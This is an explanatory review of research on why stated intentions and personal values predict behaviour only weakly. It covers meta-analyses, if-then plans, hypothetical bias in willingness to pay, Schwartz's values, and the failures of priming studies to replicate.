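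The link between intentions and behaviour weakens with time. In research on condom use, the two correlated at .60 after one month but at only .12 after a year. The most likely reason is that people change their plans. Researchers asked students twice, five weeks apart, how much they intended to study over the winter vacation. Intention and studying correlated at .58 among students whose intentions had stayed much the same, but at only .08 among those whose intentions had shifted. Some students in the second group may have changed their intentions again after the second survey and then acted on the new ones.

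### Does changing an intention change the behaviour?

A correlation can't show that intentions cause behaviour. Somebody who has swum every Tuesday for ten years will intend to swim next Tuesday and will do it, but she would probably have gone without forming any intention. In the studies that controlled for past behaviour, Conner and Norman find that doing so lowers the average correlation from .42 to .22. They caution that this adjustment may overcorrect, because researchers usually measure past and later behaviour in the same way, which makes the two look more alike.

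Experiments avoid this problem. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments in which researchers assigned people at random to a treatment or a comparison group and the treatment strengthened their intentions. They expressed the results as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread among individuals:

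d = (mean of treated group − mean of comparison group) / standard deviation

Webb and Sheeran found an average effect (*d*) of 0.66 on intentions and 0.36 on behaviour. If the comparison group exercises for an average of 2 hours a week, with a standard deviation of 1 hour, a *d* of 0.36 means the treated group averages 2.36 hours. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen treated person has a stronger intention than a randomly chosen untreated one 68% of the time, and does more of the behaviour 60% of the time.

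Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation intentions*, take this as a sign that people's intentions control their behaviour less than the correlations suggest, but the two averages alone don't show that. A correlation of .53 means that people who differ by one standard deviation in intention differ by an average of .53 standard deviations in behaviour. If that relationship were entirely causal, raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations would raise behaviour by 0.35 (0.66 × .53), close to the 0.36 found in the experiments.

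The better evidence for their conclusion comes from 15 further experiments in which the treatment barely changed intentions (*d* = 0.07). Behaviour still changed by 0.20, so the treatments must have worked partly in other ways, such as by making people more confident that they could do the thing. The main 47 experiments changed intention by 0.59 more than these 15 did, and behaviour by 0.16 more. That is about .27 of a standard deviation in behaviour for each standard deviation in intention, half of what the correlation of .53 implies and close to the .22 that remains after allowing for past behaviour. This estimate is rough because the two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways.

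Intentions seem to have some causal effect on behaviour. Across Webb and Sheeran's experiments, the treatments that changed intentions more also changed behaviour more (*r* = .57). But later reviews give different estimates of the effect's size. In 11 experiments on physical activity, a change of 0.45 in intentions went with a change of only 0.15 in behaviour, while in 25 experiments on exercise and diet, intentions changed by 0.64 and behaviour by 0.41.

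### Who fails to follow through?

People can be inconsistent in two ways, by not doing what they intended or by doing what they did not intend. Sheeran separated the two in studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening. The table gives the median results, and each row adds up to 100%.

| | Acted | Did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to act | 53% | 47% |
| Did not intend to act | 7% | 93% |

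Almost half of the people who intended to act did not, while very few of those who didn't intend to act did. If the two groups were the same size, people who failed to follow through would make up 87% of the mismatches between intention and action. The two kinds of mismatch would be equally common only if people without the intention outnumbered those with it by nearly seven to one.

The table also shows how intention and behaviour can correlate fairly strongly even when many people fail to do what they intend. With equal numbers in the two rows, the correlation is .50, which psychologists call a large effect. Most of that predictive power comes from the bottom row. Someone who says she won't go for a screening is very unlikely to go, but saying she will go predicts whether she does only slightly better than a coin toss.

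Lawrence Linn found the same pattern in 1965. He asked white female students whether they would release photographs of themselves with a Black man for various purposes related to improving race relations. Those who said they were unwilling signed very few releases when later asked to. Only about half of those who said they were very willing followed through.

The asymmetry partly depends on the kind of act. Exercise, screening and signing a release all take some effort and most people admire them, so people can easily say they intend to do them and then not do them. The rows could look quite different for a temptation. Marta intended to order the stew but ordered the steak. If a researcher counts ordering the stew as the act, she intended to act and did not, but if the act is ordering the steak, she did something she had not intended to do.

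Sorting people into four groups also makes failure look more complete than it is. Someone who planned three runs and went on two may be put in the same group as someone who planned three and went on none.

### Why intentions fail

People who don't do what they intended often say that they forgot. Prestwich and colleagues describe a study of women who had intended to examine their breasts for lumps but had not done so. Of these women, 70% said they had forgotten. The true share may be lower, because forgetting is a more comfortable reason to give than not having cared enough. But laboratory research confirms that people can forget intentions quickly. In one experiment, 8% of healthy young participants forgot to do something they had intended to do after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when the researchers divided their attention.

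People can act out of habit instead of following an intention, even one they would remember if they stopped to think. If Marta has ordered steak at the same restaurant for twenty Fridays, seeing the table and the waiter may be enough to make her order it again. But Sheeran and Webb report that intentions predict behaviour better as people gain some experience with it, because their intentions become more stable. With a great deal of experience, the behaviour becomes automatic and intentions predict it less well again.

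Some people can't do what they intend. Someone who plans to give blood may learn at the clinic that she isn't eligible. Others lack the money, time or skill, which may be why intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances. Many acts also need preparation, and a person who firmly intends to use a condom can't if nobody has bought one. How much control people think they have adds little to predictions of whether they will attend an exercise class, but in a study of smokers it explained an extra 12% of the variation in smoking.

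The remaining cause is a change of mind. Of the people in one study who had intended to exercise and didn't, 45% said they had been too busy, which usually means something else seemed more important that day. People who make plans while calm or well fed also underestimate how they will feel when they are aroused or hungry. It is debatable whether these cases are failures. If Marta smells the grill and decides she wants steak, her order matches her intention at that moment, although it contradicts the one she stated on Monday.

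Intentions vary a good deal from day to day. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the cross-section*, cite one study in which about half of the variation in intentions to be physically active was within the same person over time, and another in which it was 71%. They also point out that the usual correlations between intentions and behavior compare different people. People who intend to exercise more may generally exercise more, but a particular person may be no more active in the weeks when her intentions are strongest, perhaps because she exercises out of habit or because her free time depends on her work.

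### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed a remedy called an implementation intention, or if-then plan. The person decides in advance what they will do when a particular opportunity to act arises. Marta's plan might be "If the waiter asks for my order on Friday, then I will ask for the stew." Unlike her original intention, this plan includes a cue that she can't easily miss.

In theory, the plan helps in two ways. The person notices the cue more readily because it is already on her mind, and she then responds without deliberating. Henk Aarts and colleagues tested the first part by asking participants to collect a coupon from a nearby room later in the session. Half planned how to collect it, and the other half planned how to spend it. Everyone then did an apparently unrelated task, judging quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Participants who had planned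 the collection were faster to recognise words connected with the route, such as "corridor". Eighty percent of them collected the coupon, compared with 50% of the others, and the faster recognition statistically accounted for the difference.

Plans can also protect people from distraction. Schoolchildren aged five to eight coped better with attractive distractions when they had formed the plan "If a distraction comes up, then I will ignore it" than when they had only resolved to ignore distractions. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 tests, Gollwitzer and Sheeran found that if-then plans had an average effect of *d* = 0.65 on whether people reached their goals. That is a large effect for a plan that takes a minute to form, and nearly twice the effect on behaviour in the experiments that strengthened intentions.

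A large field experiment was much less encouraging. In *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018) asked some members of a private gym to choose the days and times when they would come over the next two weeks, and asked others to record the days they had exercised in the previous two weeks. Planning made no difference to attendance, although most participants believed that planning helps and clearly took the task seriously. The experiment had 877 participants, enough to estimate the lack of effect precisely. In the published version, the researchers contrast this result with other large experiments in which asking people when and where they would act did increase vaccination, screening and voting.

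Those are all one-time acts, which are easy to forget or put off. A gym member has to find the time and energy every few days, and she is unlikely to miss a visit because she forgot about the gym. Keeping a record may be more useful for that kind of goal. Sheeran and Webb cite a meta-analysis of 138 programmes that got people to monitor their progress, for instance in a food diary, and these changed behaviour by *d* = 0.40.

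The reason if-then plans sometimes work is also in some doubt. Ajzen and two co-authors asked people to return a short survey about television news. An explicit commitment to return it worked as well as an if-then plan, and people who made both did no better than people who only made the commitment. So part of the benefit of if-then plans may come from making a commitment. But that can't easily explain the faster word recognition in the coupon experiment, and quite possibly both explanations are right.

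### Easy words and hard acts

Donald Campbell's explanation of LaPiere's results is that refusing guests by letter is easier than refusing them in person. This explanation does not depend on anyone forgetting or changing their mind. It applies wherever a statement and an act test the same disposition and one test is easier to pass, just as a mediocre high jumper can clear one metre but not two without being inconsistent.

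The Rasch model, which psychologists also use to score exams, puts this into mathematics. If *θ* is the strength of a person's disposition and *δ* is the difficulty of an act, the chance that the person performs it is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

Suppose that saying yes to a charity has a difficulty of −1 and giving the money has a difficulty of 1.

| Disposition (*θ*) | Says yes | Gives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
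| Strong (2) | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| Moderate (0) | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| Weak (−2) | 27% | 5% | 22 points |

The gap between intending and acting is widest for people in the middle. The model also implies that few people should fail the easy test (intending to act) and pass the hard one (acting). This fits the data well, since only 7% of people act without having intended to.

LaPiere's results also fit Campbell's idea, but they hardly test it. If a single disposition lay behind both responses, about nine in ten of the establishments that replied were prejudiced enough to refuse in writing but not prejudiced enough to refuse the couple in person. This is believable if it is very awkward to turn away guests who are standing at the desk. But LaPiere had no separate measure of prejudice, so Campbell could have explained almost any result in which more places refused by letter than in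 person. An establishment that refused the couple in person and then accepted by letter would have counted against him, but there can have been at most one, because only one turned the couple away.

A stricter test of Campbell's account is to measure people's dispositions separately and check whether the inconsistent people have moderate ones. Ajzen found that they did not in an experiment on hypothetical and real donations, and Sheeran got a similar result when he reanalysed data on exercise. In support of Campbell, Florian Kaiser and colleagues ranked 50 environmental behaviours by difficulty and used a Rasch model to predict how likely a person was to perform each one. But they inferred each person's disposition from those same behaviours, and Ajzen and colleagues object that it is unclear whether such a score represents an attitude, a value or just a tendency to act. Campbell's account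 probably explains some broken intentions, but people who are strongly in favour of something also fail to do it.

### Hypothetical bias

Economists have measured the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. In a typical experiment, they ask one group what it would pay for a good and offer the same good for sale to another group. Random assignment makes the groups comparable. Some experimenters instead test the same people both ways, which shows who is inconsistent, but people may then pay more to stick to their first answer. A third design compares survey answers with what people do in a later market or a binding vote.

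In the first two designs, people often decide within minutes of hearing about the good, so they have little chance to forget, and experimenters can make paying as easy as answering. This removes several of the reasons people don't follow through on plans to exercise or get screened. The main remaining difference between saying and doing is whether people have to spend money.

Researchers usually measure how much people overstate what they would pay by dividing the average hypothetical payment by the average real one. In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated by a factor of about three on average. The exaggeration was smaller for private goods, which people buy for themselves, than for public goods such as a cleaner river. James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies in 2005 and found a mean ratio of 2.60 but a median of only 1.35.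 A few studies raised the mean because their ratios were enormous, as can easily happen when real payments are close to zero. The median better represents a typical case, and it implies that people who say they would pay $27 on average will actually pay about $20.

The same ratio of averages could result if everyone overstated by a third, or if most people answered accurately while a minority promised money and gave none. Scaling down each person's answer would predict what that person will do only in the first case.

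One way researchers have tried to reduce the bias is to warn people about it. In a 1999 study, Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor told participants that people tend to overstate what they would pay in hypothetical votes, and asked them to vote as if they really had to pay. The hypothetical votes then came close to the real ones. List used a similar warning in auctions of sports cards. It worked for ordinary collectors but not for experienced dealers, possibly because the dealers already had a firm idea of what the cards were worth.

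Another method is to ask people how sure they are of their answer. Patricia Champ and colleagues asked people whether they would donate towards removing old roads near the Grand Canyon, then asked those who said yes to rate their certainty from 1 to 10. When the researchers counted only the people who answered 10, hypothetical donations matched real ones. Other studies have found a match at a lower cut-off, such as 8, so it is hard to know which cut-off to use where nobody has observed real payments. The results still suggest that many people who say yes have some idea of how likely they are to follow through, which a plain yes or no doesn't record.

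The bias also shrinks when respondents believe their answers will have consequences, as instructions to an AI agent do. Robert Johnston surveyed residents of a Rhode Island village about paying for a public water supply, shortly before they voted on it in a binding referendum. Their survey answers closely matched the vote.

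## How strongly are personal values related to behaviour?

In most of the studies of intentions, researchers asked people about one act and then checked whether they did it. A value doesn't name a particular act, so psychologists who compare values with behaviour usually look at how often people do a range of things the value should encourage.

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, were the first to study how values relate to behaviour across all ten Schwartz values. In three studies, they chose common acts that should each express mainly one value, then compared how important the values were to people with how often those people performed the acts. The acts for benevolence included keeping promises and lending things to neighbours, according to Roccas and Sagiv (2017), in a book also titled *Values and Behavior*.

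Each set of acts correlated most highly with the value the researchers had assigned to it, and also correlated positively with neighbouring values on the circle. Bardi and Schwartz call the relation between values and behaviour strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Most people rank benevolence at or near the top of their values, but it is among the weakest predictors of how they behave.

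Even the strong results probably overstate how well values predict behaviour in general, because the researchers chose behaviours that closely fit the values. Knowing that someone values tradition may help predict whether she celebrates religious holidays, but most of what she does in a week is not among the behaviours chosen for these studies.

### Do social norms hide the link?

Bardi and Schwartz attribute the marginal results to social norms, which would weaken the link between values and behaviour much as social pressure does for attitudes. Nearly everyone keeps promises to friends, whether or not they care much about benevolence. Hardly anyone is under pressure to go skydiving, so those who do are mostly people who want excitement. If this explanation is right, benevolence may motivate people as much as stimulation does.

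The idea is sensible and widely cited, but the few later tests have given it little support. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes two of them. Schwartz and colleagues looked for the pattern in four countries and found it only in Italy, and Schwartz and Butenko did not find it.

A duller possibility is that people differ less in how much they value benevolence than in how much they value excitement. If almost everybody gives similar ratings, the ratings can't separate those who act from those who don't. The figures that Yang and colleagues give for their own 532 participants allow a rough check. On a six-point scale, the standard deviation of the ratings averages 0.93 for the two values in the strong group, 0.92 for the moderate group and 0.80 for the marginal group. If a value affects behaviour equally in both cases but people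 differ less on it, the correlation *r* shrinks to

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where *u* is the ratio of the two standard deviations. Here *u* is 0.80/0.93, or 0.86, and a correlation of .40 would fall only to about .35. The narrower spread works in the right direction, then, but it is too small to turn a strong relation into a marginal one.

### When one person reports both

Most studies in this field ask the same people about both their values and their behaviour. The way a person answers questions can then affect both sets of answers and inflate the correlation between them, a problem called single-source inflation. People also have a motive to make the two agree, because someone who is pleased with her values will probably want to believe that she lives by them. When Roccas and Sagiv asked people how satisfied they were with their own values, the average answer was above 4.3 out of 5.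 People also saw their values as closer to their ideal selves than their personality traits were.

A simple model shows how much a shared reporting habit can inflate the correlation between values and behaviour. Suppose a person's score on a value questionnaire is .8 times her true value, plus .4 times a reporting habit, plus random error. Her account of her own behaviour is .8 times her true behaviour, plus .4 times the same habit, plus a separate random error. Every score has a variance of 1, and the habit is unrelated to her true values or behaviour. The observed correlation is then .64 (.8 × .8) times the true correlation, plus .16 (.4 × .4) from the habit. If the true correlation is .20, the researcher will find .64 × .20 + .16 ≈ .29.

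If somebody else reports the behaviour equally accurately but has unrelated reporting habits, the second term disappears.

| True correlation | She reports both | Someone else reports her behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .16 | 0 |
| .20 | .29 | .13 |
| .40 | .42 | .26 |
| .60 | .54 | .38 |

With these figures, self-reports inflate a weak correlation by about half and show a small correlation where none exists. Reports from someone else understate every correlation, because measurement error pulls correlations towards zero. In self-reports, measurement error cancels out the inflation when the true correlation is about .44, and above that self-reports understate it too.

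In 2017 Schwartz and colleagues published a study in which 1,857 people in four countries rated both their own behaviour and a partner's. Comparing a person's stated values with the partner's ratings keeps that person's reporting habits out of the behaviour score, but the measure is still imperfect. The partner may not see what the person does at work, and if the partner's rating reflected only .5 of the person's true behaviour, a true correlation of .20 would appear as .08. The partner has also heard the person talk about what matters to them, and may base the ratings partly on that. Inflation in the self-rated results therefore can't be assumed to explain the whole gap between self-rated and partner-rated results, and some could still be present if the two agreed.

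That study also tested whether opposing values have opposite effects on behaviour. Skimina and colleagues summarise the results as showing that they do, with values on one side of the circle encouraging an act and values on the other side discouraging it. To predict whether someone will help a colleague when it means missing her own deadline, a researcher should therefore ask about achievement as well as benevolence.

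The pattern across values also gives some reason to trust self-reports. Yang and colleagues gave questionnaires about 19 values and 85 acts to participants from 31 ethnic minorities, mostly students, who usually completed them in one sitting of 30 to 45 minutes. Correlations can be inflated when the same people report both their values and their behaviour, and this design is close to the worst case. Yet 13 of the 19 values correlated most highly with the acts for that value or for one of its neighbours, compared with about three expected by chance. A general habit such as agreeing with everything can't explain this pattern, because it would raise the correlation of every value with every kind of act. Centring the ratings also removes much of that habit's effect.

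A more specific self-image could produce the pattern. A man who thinks of himself as adventurous may rate excitement highly and remember his holidays as riskier than they were. Neither centring nor the position of the values on the circle can distinguish him from a man who really takes risks.

### Everyday acts that nobody chose for their fit

Skimina and colleagues studied how values relate to ordinary behaviour, including behaviour with no obvious connection to values. In their first study, 703 people in Poland said how often in the past year they had done each of 209 everyday activities from an existing inventory, such as washing dishes and betting on sport. They rated 19 values about two weeks later, which made it harder for them to keep their answers consistent.

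Most correlations were weak. Only tradition and self-direction of thought (the freedom to develop one's own ideas) correlated moderately with several behaviours. The examples below adjust for age and gender, which matters because young people, for instance, both value pleasure more and drink more.

| Value | Act | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Listened to a religious programme | .37 |
| Self-direction of thought | Bought a book | .32 |
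| Hedonism | Got drunk | .26 |
| Protection of nature | Changed a habit to have less impact on the environment | .25 |
| Stimulation | Tried something completely new | .17 |
| Justice and protection for all people | Gave money to charity | .05 |
| Caring for people one is close to | Volunteered for a club or organisation | .04 |

The correlations in the third and fourth rows are about as high as any outside religion and books. At .25, someone who is above the median in valuing nature has a 58% chance of also being above the median in changing habits for nature's sake. The weak correlations in the last two rows are more surprising, although benevolence concerns friends and family, so its weak relation with volunteering for an organisation is understandable. But giving to charity seems a fair expression of concern for all people, and it correlated more strongly with tradition (.13). Nearly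 nine in ten participants believed in God, and almost all of those were Catholics, so much of their giving may have been to church collections.

For each value, the researchers then combined the ten acts that correlated most strongly with it, after reversing the negative ones. The values' correlations with these combined scores ranged from .25 to .45, with an average of .32. These figures are too high, because the researchers chose the acts and calculated the correlations in the same sample, so some acts were probably chosen because of chance correlations. In a sample of 703 people, a value unrelated to all 209 acts would still correlate at about .09 on average with the ten acts chosen this way. If those acts were unrelated to each other, the value's correlation with their sum would be about .09 × √10, or .28. If they correlated with each other at .10, it would be about .20.

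Tradition and self-direction of thought, both at .45, are well above that range, but tolerance, at .25, is not. Although Bardi and Schwartz had put stimulation in their strongest group, here it reached only .33, hardly more than the two kinds of benevolence (.31 and .32). This may be because Bardi and Schwartz chose behaviours to express particular values, while an inventory of everyday life includes few that would appeal to people who like danger.

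A behaviour can also correlate weakly with a value because people do the same thing for different reasons. Skimina and colleagues cite work by Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and co-authors on acts that express one value for some people and an opposing value for others. One student may volunteer at a food bank because she worries about hungry families, and another because it will look good on a job application. If both motives are common, volunteering will correlate with neither value, even though both students are acting on their values.

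In their second study, Skimina and colleagues look at values while people are acting. They distinguish a value trait, the lasting importance a person gives to a value, from a value state, the value's importance in guiding what she is doing at a particular moment. Someone with a strong benevolence trait is more sensitive than other people to situations that call for kindness, but she is not always in a benevolent state, because some activities, such as filling in a tax return, may not call for kindness.

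To measure value states, the researchers contacted 374 people seven times a day for a week. Each time, participants described in their own words what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and rated how important each of nine values had been to them at the time. They described 9,416 acts, about 25 per person. The researchers then looked for the activities in which each value was most important, and found meaningful associations between values and activities.

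People have little time to forget what they did in the past quarter of an hour, so these reports should be more accurate than estimates for a whole year. But they don't show whether values predict behaviour, because people rate what was important to them after they have acted. A father who has just bathed his daughter will probably say that caring for others was important to him at the time, and he may be inferring this from the bath. A test of prediction would need a rating made beforehand, such as a questionnaire he filled in last month.

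### People who care a great deal about a value

The average correlation could be misleading if values guide some people much more than others. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, tested this in a large and varied sample. They used quantile correlations, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, estimate the strength of the relation at different points on the scale, such as among people who rate a value very low or very high.

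The relation was stronger among people who rated the value as more important. For example, people who care more about tradition perform more traditional acts, but how much they care predicts their behaviour better among those who care a lot than among those who care little.

This might partly be because behaviour varies little among people who hold a value weakly. People who don't value tradition, for example, may all perform traditional acts rarely or never, which would leave as little variation to predict as there was in LaPiere's study. But Lee and colleagues also found the pattern for behaviour that circumstances strongly influence, such as the share of their spending that people devote to clothes and shoes. Almost everyone buys clothes, so a lack of variation is a less convincing explanation there.

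Lake, Sneddon and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, tested whether the pattern lasts by comparing Australian adults' values with their behaviour one and two years later. Their analyses included between 2,333 and 3,135 people. Values that people had rated as highly important still correlated more strongly with later behaviour than less important values did. This held for sets of acts chosen to express each value and, for tradition and universalism, also for charitable donations.

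Because of the delay, a good mood on the day of the survey can't explain the result. A lasting self-image still could, since people who saw themselves as traditional in the first year will mostly see themselves that way in the third. The relationship between values and behaviour will also weaken somewhat over two years because values shift a little. Roccas and Sagiv cite a study in which people's ratings of the same values, two years apart, correlated at .50 to .66.

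The values a person ranks highest are the most useful for predicting their behaviour. Even a passionately stated value does not guarantee that the person will act on it, because the relation between values and behaviour can be stronger for high-ranked values than for low-ranked ones and still leave most individual cases unexplained.

### Games, votes and purchases

So far, nearly all the evidence comes from people describing their own behaviour, or from their partners describing it. Researchers have recorded the behaviour itself much less often, and mostly in small experiments with students.

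In one of these, Schwartz had 90 Israeli students fill in his value survey and then play a game for money. Each student chose one of three ways to divide money with an unidentified partner from the group. The cooperative choice was to take the equivalent of €1 and give the partner €0.80. This gave the partner the most and cost the player at most €0.20 compared with the other two options. Cooperation correlated at .38 with benevolence, .32 with universalism and −.37 with power. The correlations also fell roughly in order around the circle of values, from benevolence to power, as the theory predicts.

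These correlations are fairly large for broad values and a single choice, and a reporting habit common to both measures can't have produced them. But with 90 participants, the true correlation with benevolence could plausibly be anywhere from about .19 to .54.

Schwartz also split the students into four groups, using the median scores on benevolence and power. Of those high on benevolence and low on power, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in the other three groups. Valuing kindness apparently made little difference to students who also valued power, an example of a trade-off between opposing values. The finding needs a larger replication, since the groups averaged only about 22 people each.

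*Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* (Nezlek, 2024) describes three further experiments. Tao and Au used a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a reward and the other has no say. Their 257 students gave more if they valued benevolence and universalism and less if they valued power and achievement. Sagiv and colleagues ran two games about contributing to charity, with 46 and 81 students. In both, students who valued power more contributed or cooperated less, while those who valued benevolence more did so more. In the second game, the researchers also varied whether values were on the students' minds, and concluded that values influenced the choices rather than the other way round.

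Including the Israeli study, the experiments had 474 participants in total. Results were consistent across the four experiments for benevolence and power, but not for other values. For example, tradition was associated with larger contributions in the first charity game, but its correlation with cooperation in the Israeli game was only .12. Samples this small can easily produce such differences by chance.

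Nezlek studied 1,655 American students, using a measure of social value orientation. This is a person's usual way of weighing rewards for herself against rewards for others, not a value in Schwartz's sense. Students made nine choices about points for themselves and an imaginary other person. In the first example Nezlek gave them, they could take 500 points and leave the other person 100, take 500 and leave 500, or take 550 and leave 300. The first choice is competitive because it creates the largest gap, the second is prosocial, and the third is individualistic because it gives the student the most points. Nezlek classified students who made at least six choices of the same kind.

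Prosocial students rated benevolence, universalism and conformity higher, while competitive and individualistic students rated hedonism, achievement and power higher. The competitive and individualistic groups didn't differ significantly from each other on any value, so values seem to indicate whether someone is generous with points, but not whether an ungenerous person is competitive or individualistic.

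Nezlek treats these choices as behaviour, and they are more specific than a rating of kindness. But the other person was hypothetical, and the students lost little by giving up 50 imaginary points. This makes the task more like a stated preference, with the same risk of hypothetical bias as a survey about donations. His sample is large enough to detect small differences reliably, which addresses part of the problem with the earlier experiments, but the results don't show what the students would do with money.

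Nezlek points out that Schwartz's benevolence items are about helping the people around you and being loyal to friends, while the other player in games that measure generosity is a stranger. He therefore added two items about being kind and trustworthy towards people in general. The ordinary benevolence scale may understate how well values predict generosity in these games because its items are about the wrong recipients.

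Measuring values by how people divide points does not necessarily predict behaviour better than a questionnaire does. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) compared how well several measures predicted prosocial behaviour, mental health and environmentally friendly behaviour in 271 students. A questionnaire on the 19 Schwartz values was the best predictor of all three. Adding social value orientation, the point-division measure, improved prediction only for environmental behaviour. Part of the questionnaire's advantage may come from shared method, since rating one's values is more like answering questions about one's habits than dividing points is.

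*Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, a meta-analysis, uses people's values to infer why they behave as they do. It compares prosocial with antisocial behaviour and finds both similarities and differences in the values behind them. So researchers can't work out which values go with harming simply by reversing the correlations for helping.

Voting matters more than points in a laboratory, and parties often compete openly over values. Before the Italian election of 2001, the centre-right emphasised the market, security and family, while the centre-left emphasised welfare, equality and tolerance. Schwartz reports a study of 2,849 adults around Rome who said which side they had voted for. With gender, age, income and education held constant, voting for the centre-right correlated at −.28 with universalism and .20 with security. These correlations are modest, but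 larger than those for income, occupation, education, gender, marital status and age, which were each below .08. Values also explained almost three times as much of the variation in the vote as the five main personality traits did.

Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen (2024), in *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries*, found relations of about the same size among 20,464 people. They used experts' ratings of where each party stands instead of sorting parties into left and right themselves. People's values shared 8% of their variance with the position of the party they voted for on cultural issues, such as same-sex marriage and national tradition, 4% with its position on the economy, and 1% with its populism. Shared variance is the square of a correlation, so these correspond to correlations of about .28, .20 and .10.

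The relation between values and voting was generally stronger among people with more education, who may know better what the parties stand for. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen point out that voting for a party could also change a person's values. Someone who votes for a party because she likes its leader may hear it talk about the environment for four years and come to value nature more. A correlation between values and a past vote can't show whether the values guided the vote or changed after it.

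Votes are also self-reported in all these studies, because the ballot is secret. The experts' ratings make the parties' positions more objective, but they don't remove the error when respondents forget how they voted or prefer not to admit it. Random memory errors will make the correlations too low, but the correlations will be too high if people tend to remember voting for the party that best fits their values now.

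Purchases are easier to check, since shops and banks keep records. But Lee and colleagues asked people how much of their spending went on clothes and shoes, and the Polish study also relied on book buyers' reports of their own habits. A person who values thrift may spend less on clothes, but she may also prefer not to add up what she has spent.

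## Why do people who state the same value act differently?

Marta and her brother could both give protecting nature the top rating in a questionnaire and still live differently. She recycles everything and flies to Spain each summer, while he drives an old diesel and hasn't flown for ten years. In *How Do Values Affect Behavior?*, Sagiv and Roccas (2021) group the ways values influence behavior under three principles: accessibility, interpretation and control. Roughly, the value has to come to mind, and the person has to see the act as serving it and be free to act. People who give a value the same rating can differ on any of these, and so act differently.

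### Does the value come to mind?

If Schwartz is right that values seldom come to mind in everyday decisions, reminding people of their values should affect what they choose. Verplanken and Holland (2002) tested this in six studies in *Motivated decision-making*. One method was priming, which means giving people a task that brings an idea to mind before they make an apparently unrelated decision. Priming environmental values led people to pay more attention to environmental information about products, give it more weight and make greener choices, for instance between television sets, but only if those values were central to how they saw themselves. In another study, people with central altruistic values donated in line with those values after the researchers had made them focus on themselves.

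People who state the same value can act differently when something reminds one of them of another value. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, found that people primed with achievement did better at a puzzle but helped the experimenter less, while priming benevolence had the opposite effects. A song or a film can bring hedonism to mind even in someone who doesn't consider it important, according to *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review of experiments.

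Much of this may not hold up today. In the best-known priming experiment, John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly after a task with words about old age. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) calculates that the 15 tests of this idea published by 2012 were compatible with effects anywhere from −0.1 to +1.0 standard deviations. Since then, large preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, have failed to reproduce the earlier effects. *Priming Behavior* (2023), a meta-analysis, still finds a role for people's goals in priming, especially when the words name a kind of behaviour, such as "achieve", but its results depend on the quality of the studies it pools.

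*Two pre-registered priming studies to unpackage value and behavior correlations* is the closest thing to a replication for values. It tested several established priming methods on a large online sample and a sample of the general population, and found no strong or consistent effect on values or choices. The values people already held did correlate with their choices, so values may affect choices without this kind of reminder.

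Perhaps subtle reminders are too weak to have an effect. Matthey and Kasser (2013), in *Values, food and bags*, used an obvious one. They sent German participants a questionnaire about their life goals, and at least two weeks later invited them to a laboratory supermarket that sold organic and conventional food at realistic prices. Participants paid from their own earnings and took the shopping home. Before they chose, half of them reflected on their values and how these affected what they bought, while the rest reflected on a neutral topic.

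The questionnaire predicted purchases poorly. People who cared more about money did not buy significantly less of the more expensive organic food, and people who cared more about health did not buy more of it. Reflecting on values did not strengthen the link. But within the group that reflected, people who mentioned universalism values shopped more sustainably than people who mentioned power. They chose which values to mention, so this doesn't show that thinking about universalism changed what they bought. They also named their values with shopping in mind, so their statements related more directly to the purchases than answers to a general questionnaire do.

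### What counts as acting on it?

Even with a value in mind, a person still has to connect an abstract word with something she can do. Psychologists call the acts and situations that people associate with a value its instantiations. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, most of them students. They were asked to list situations in which a value mattered and what the people in those situations do. Across 23 values, only 14 examples were given by at least half of the respondents in any one country. For protecting the environment, the only one was putting rubbish in the bin, which 62% of the Brazilians mentioned and 3% of the Indians. For equality, the only one was equal opportunities for all, also in Brazil. No example of either value was given by at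 least half of the British respondents.

People within each country disagreed so much that few differences between countries stood out, though the researchers had expected large ones. When asked about equality, some thought of treating all children the same, others of equal pay for women, and others of abolishing racism. The method may exaggerate the variety a little, because only about 35 people per country answered for each value, and many of the Indian answers, which the students wrote in English, were hard to interpret.

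People usually recognise an act as an example of a value even if they would not have thought of it themselves. In a second study, Brazilian and British students matched acts to values. The Brazilians clearly favoured the expected value for 94 of 138 acts, and the British for 110 of 137. Outright disagreement was rare, but 83% of the British respondents matched "Living your own life and not following the crowd" to freedom, while 84% of the Brazilians matched it to self-discipline. These values lie on opposing sides of Schwartz's circle. Unless the translation changed the meaning, the two groups had very different ideas of what such a life involves.

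An experiment on equality suggests that how people act on a value depends on which examples of it come to mind. Maio and three co-authors asked some participants why equality matters when an employer chooses between a man and a woman, and others why it matters when the choice is between a left-handed and a right-handed person. A third group explained why they liked their favourite drink. Hanel and colleagues report that those who had thought about gender showed less bias towards their own group in a later task than the other participants did. Yet participants considered both kinds of discrimination equally unfair. The most likely reason for the difference is that handedness is an unusual example, so it brought fewer other cases of unfairness to mind.

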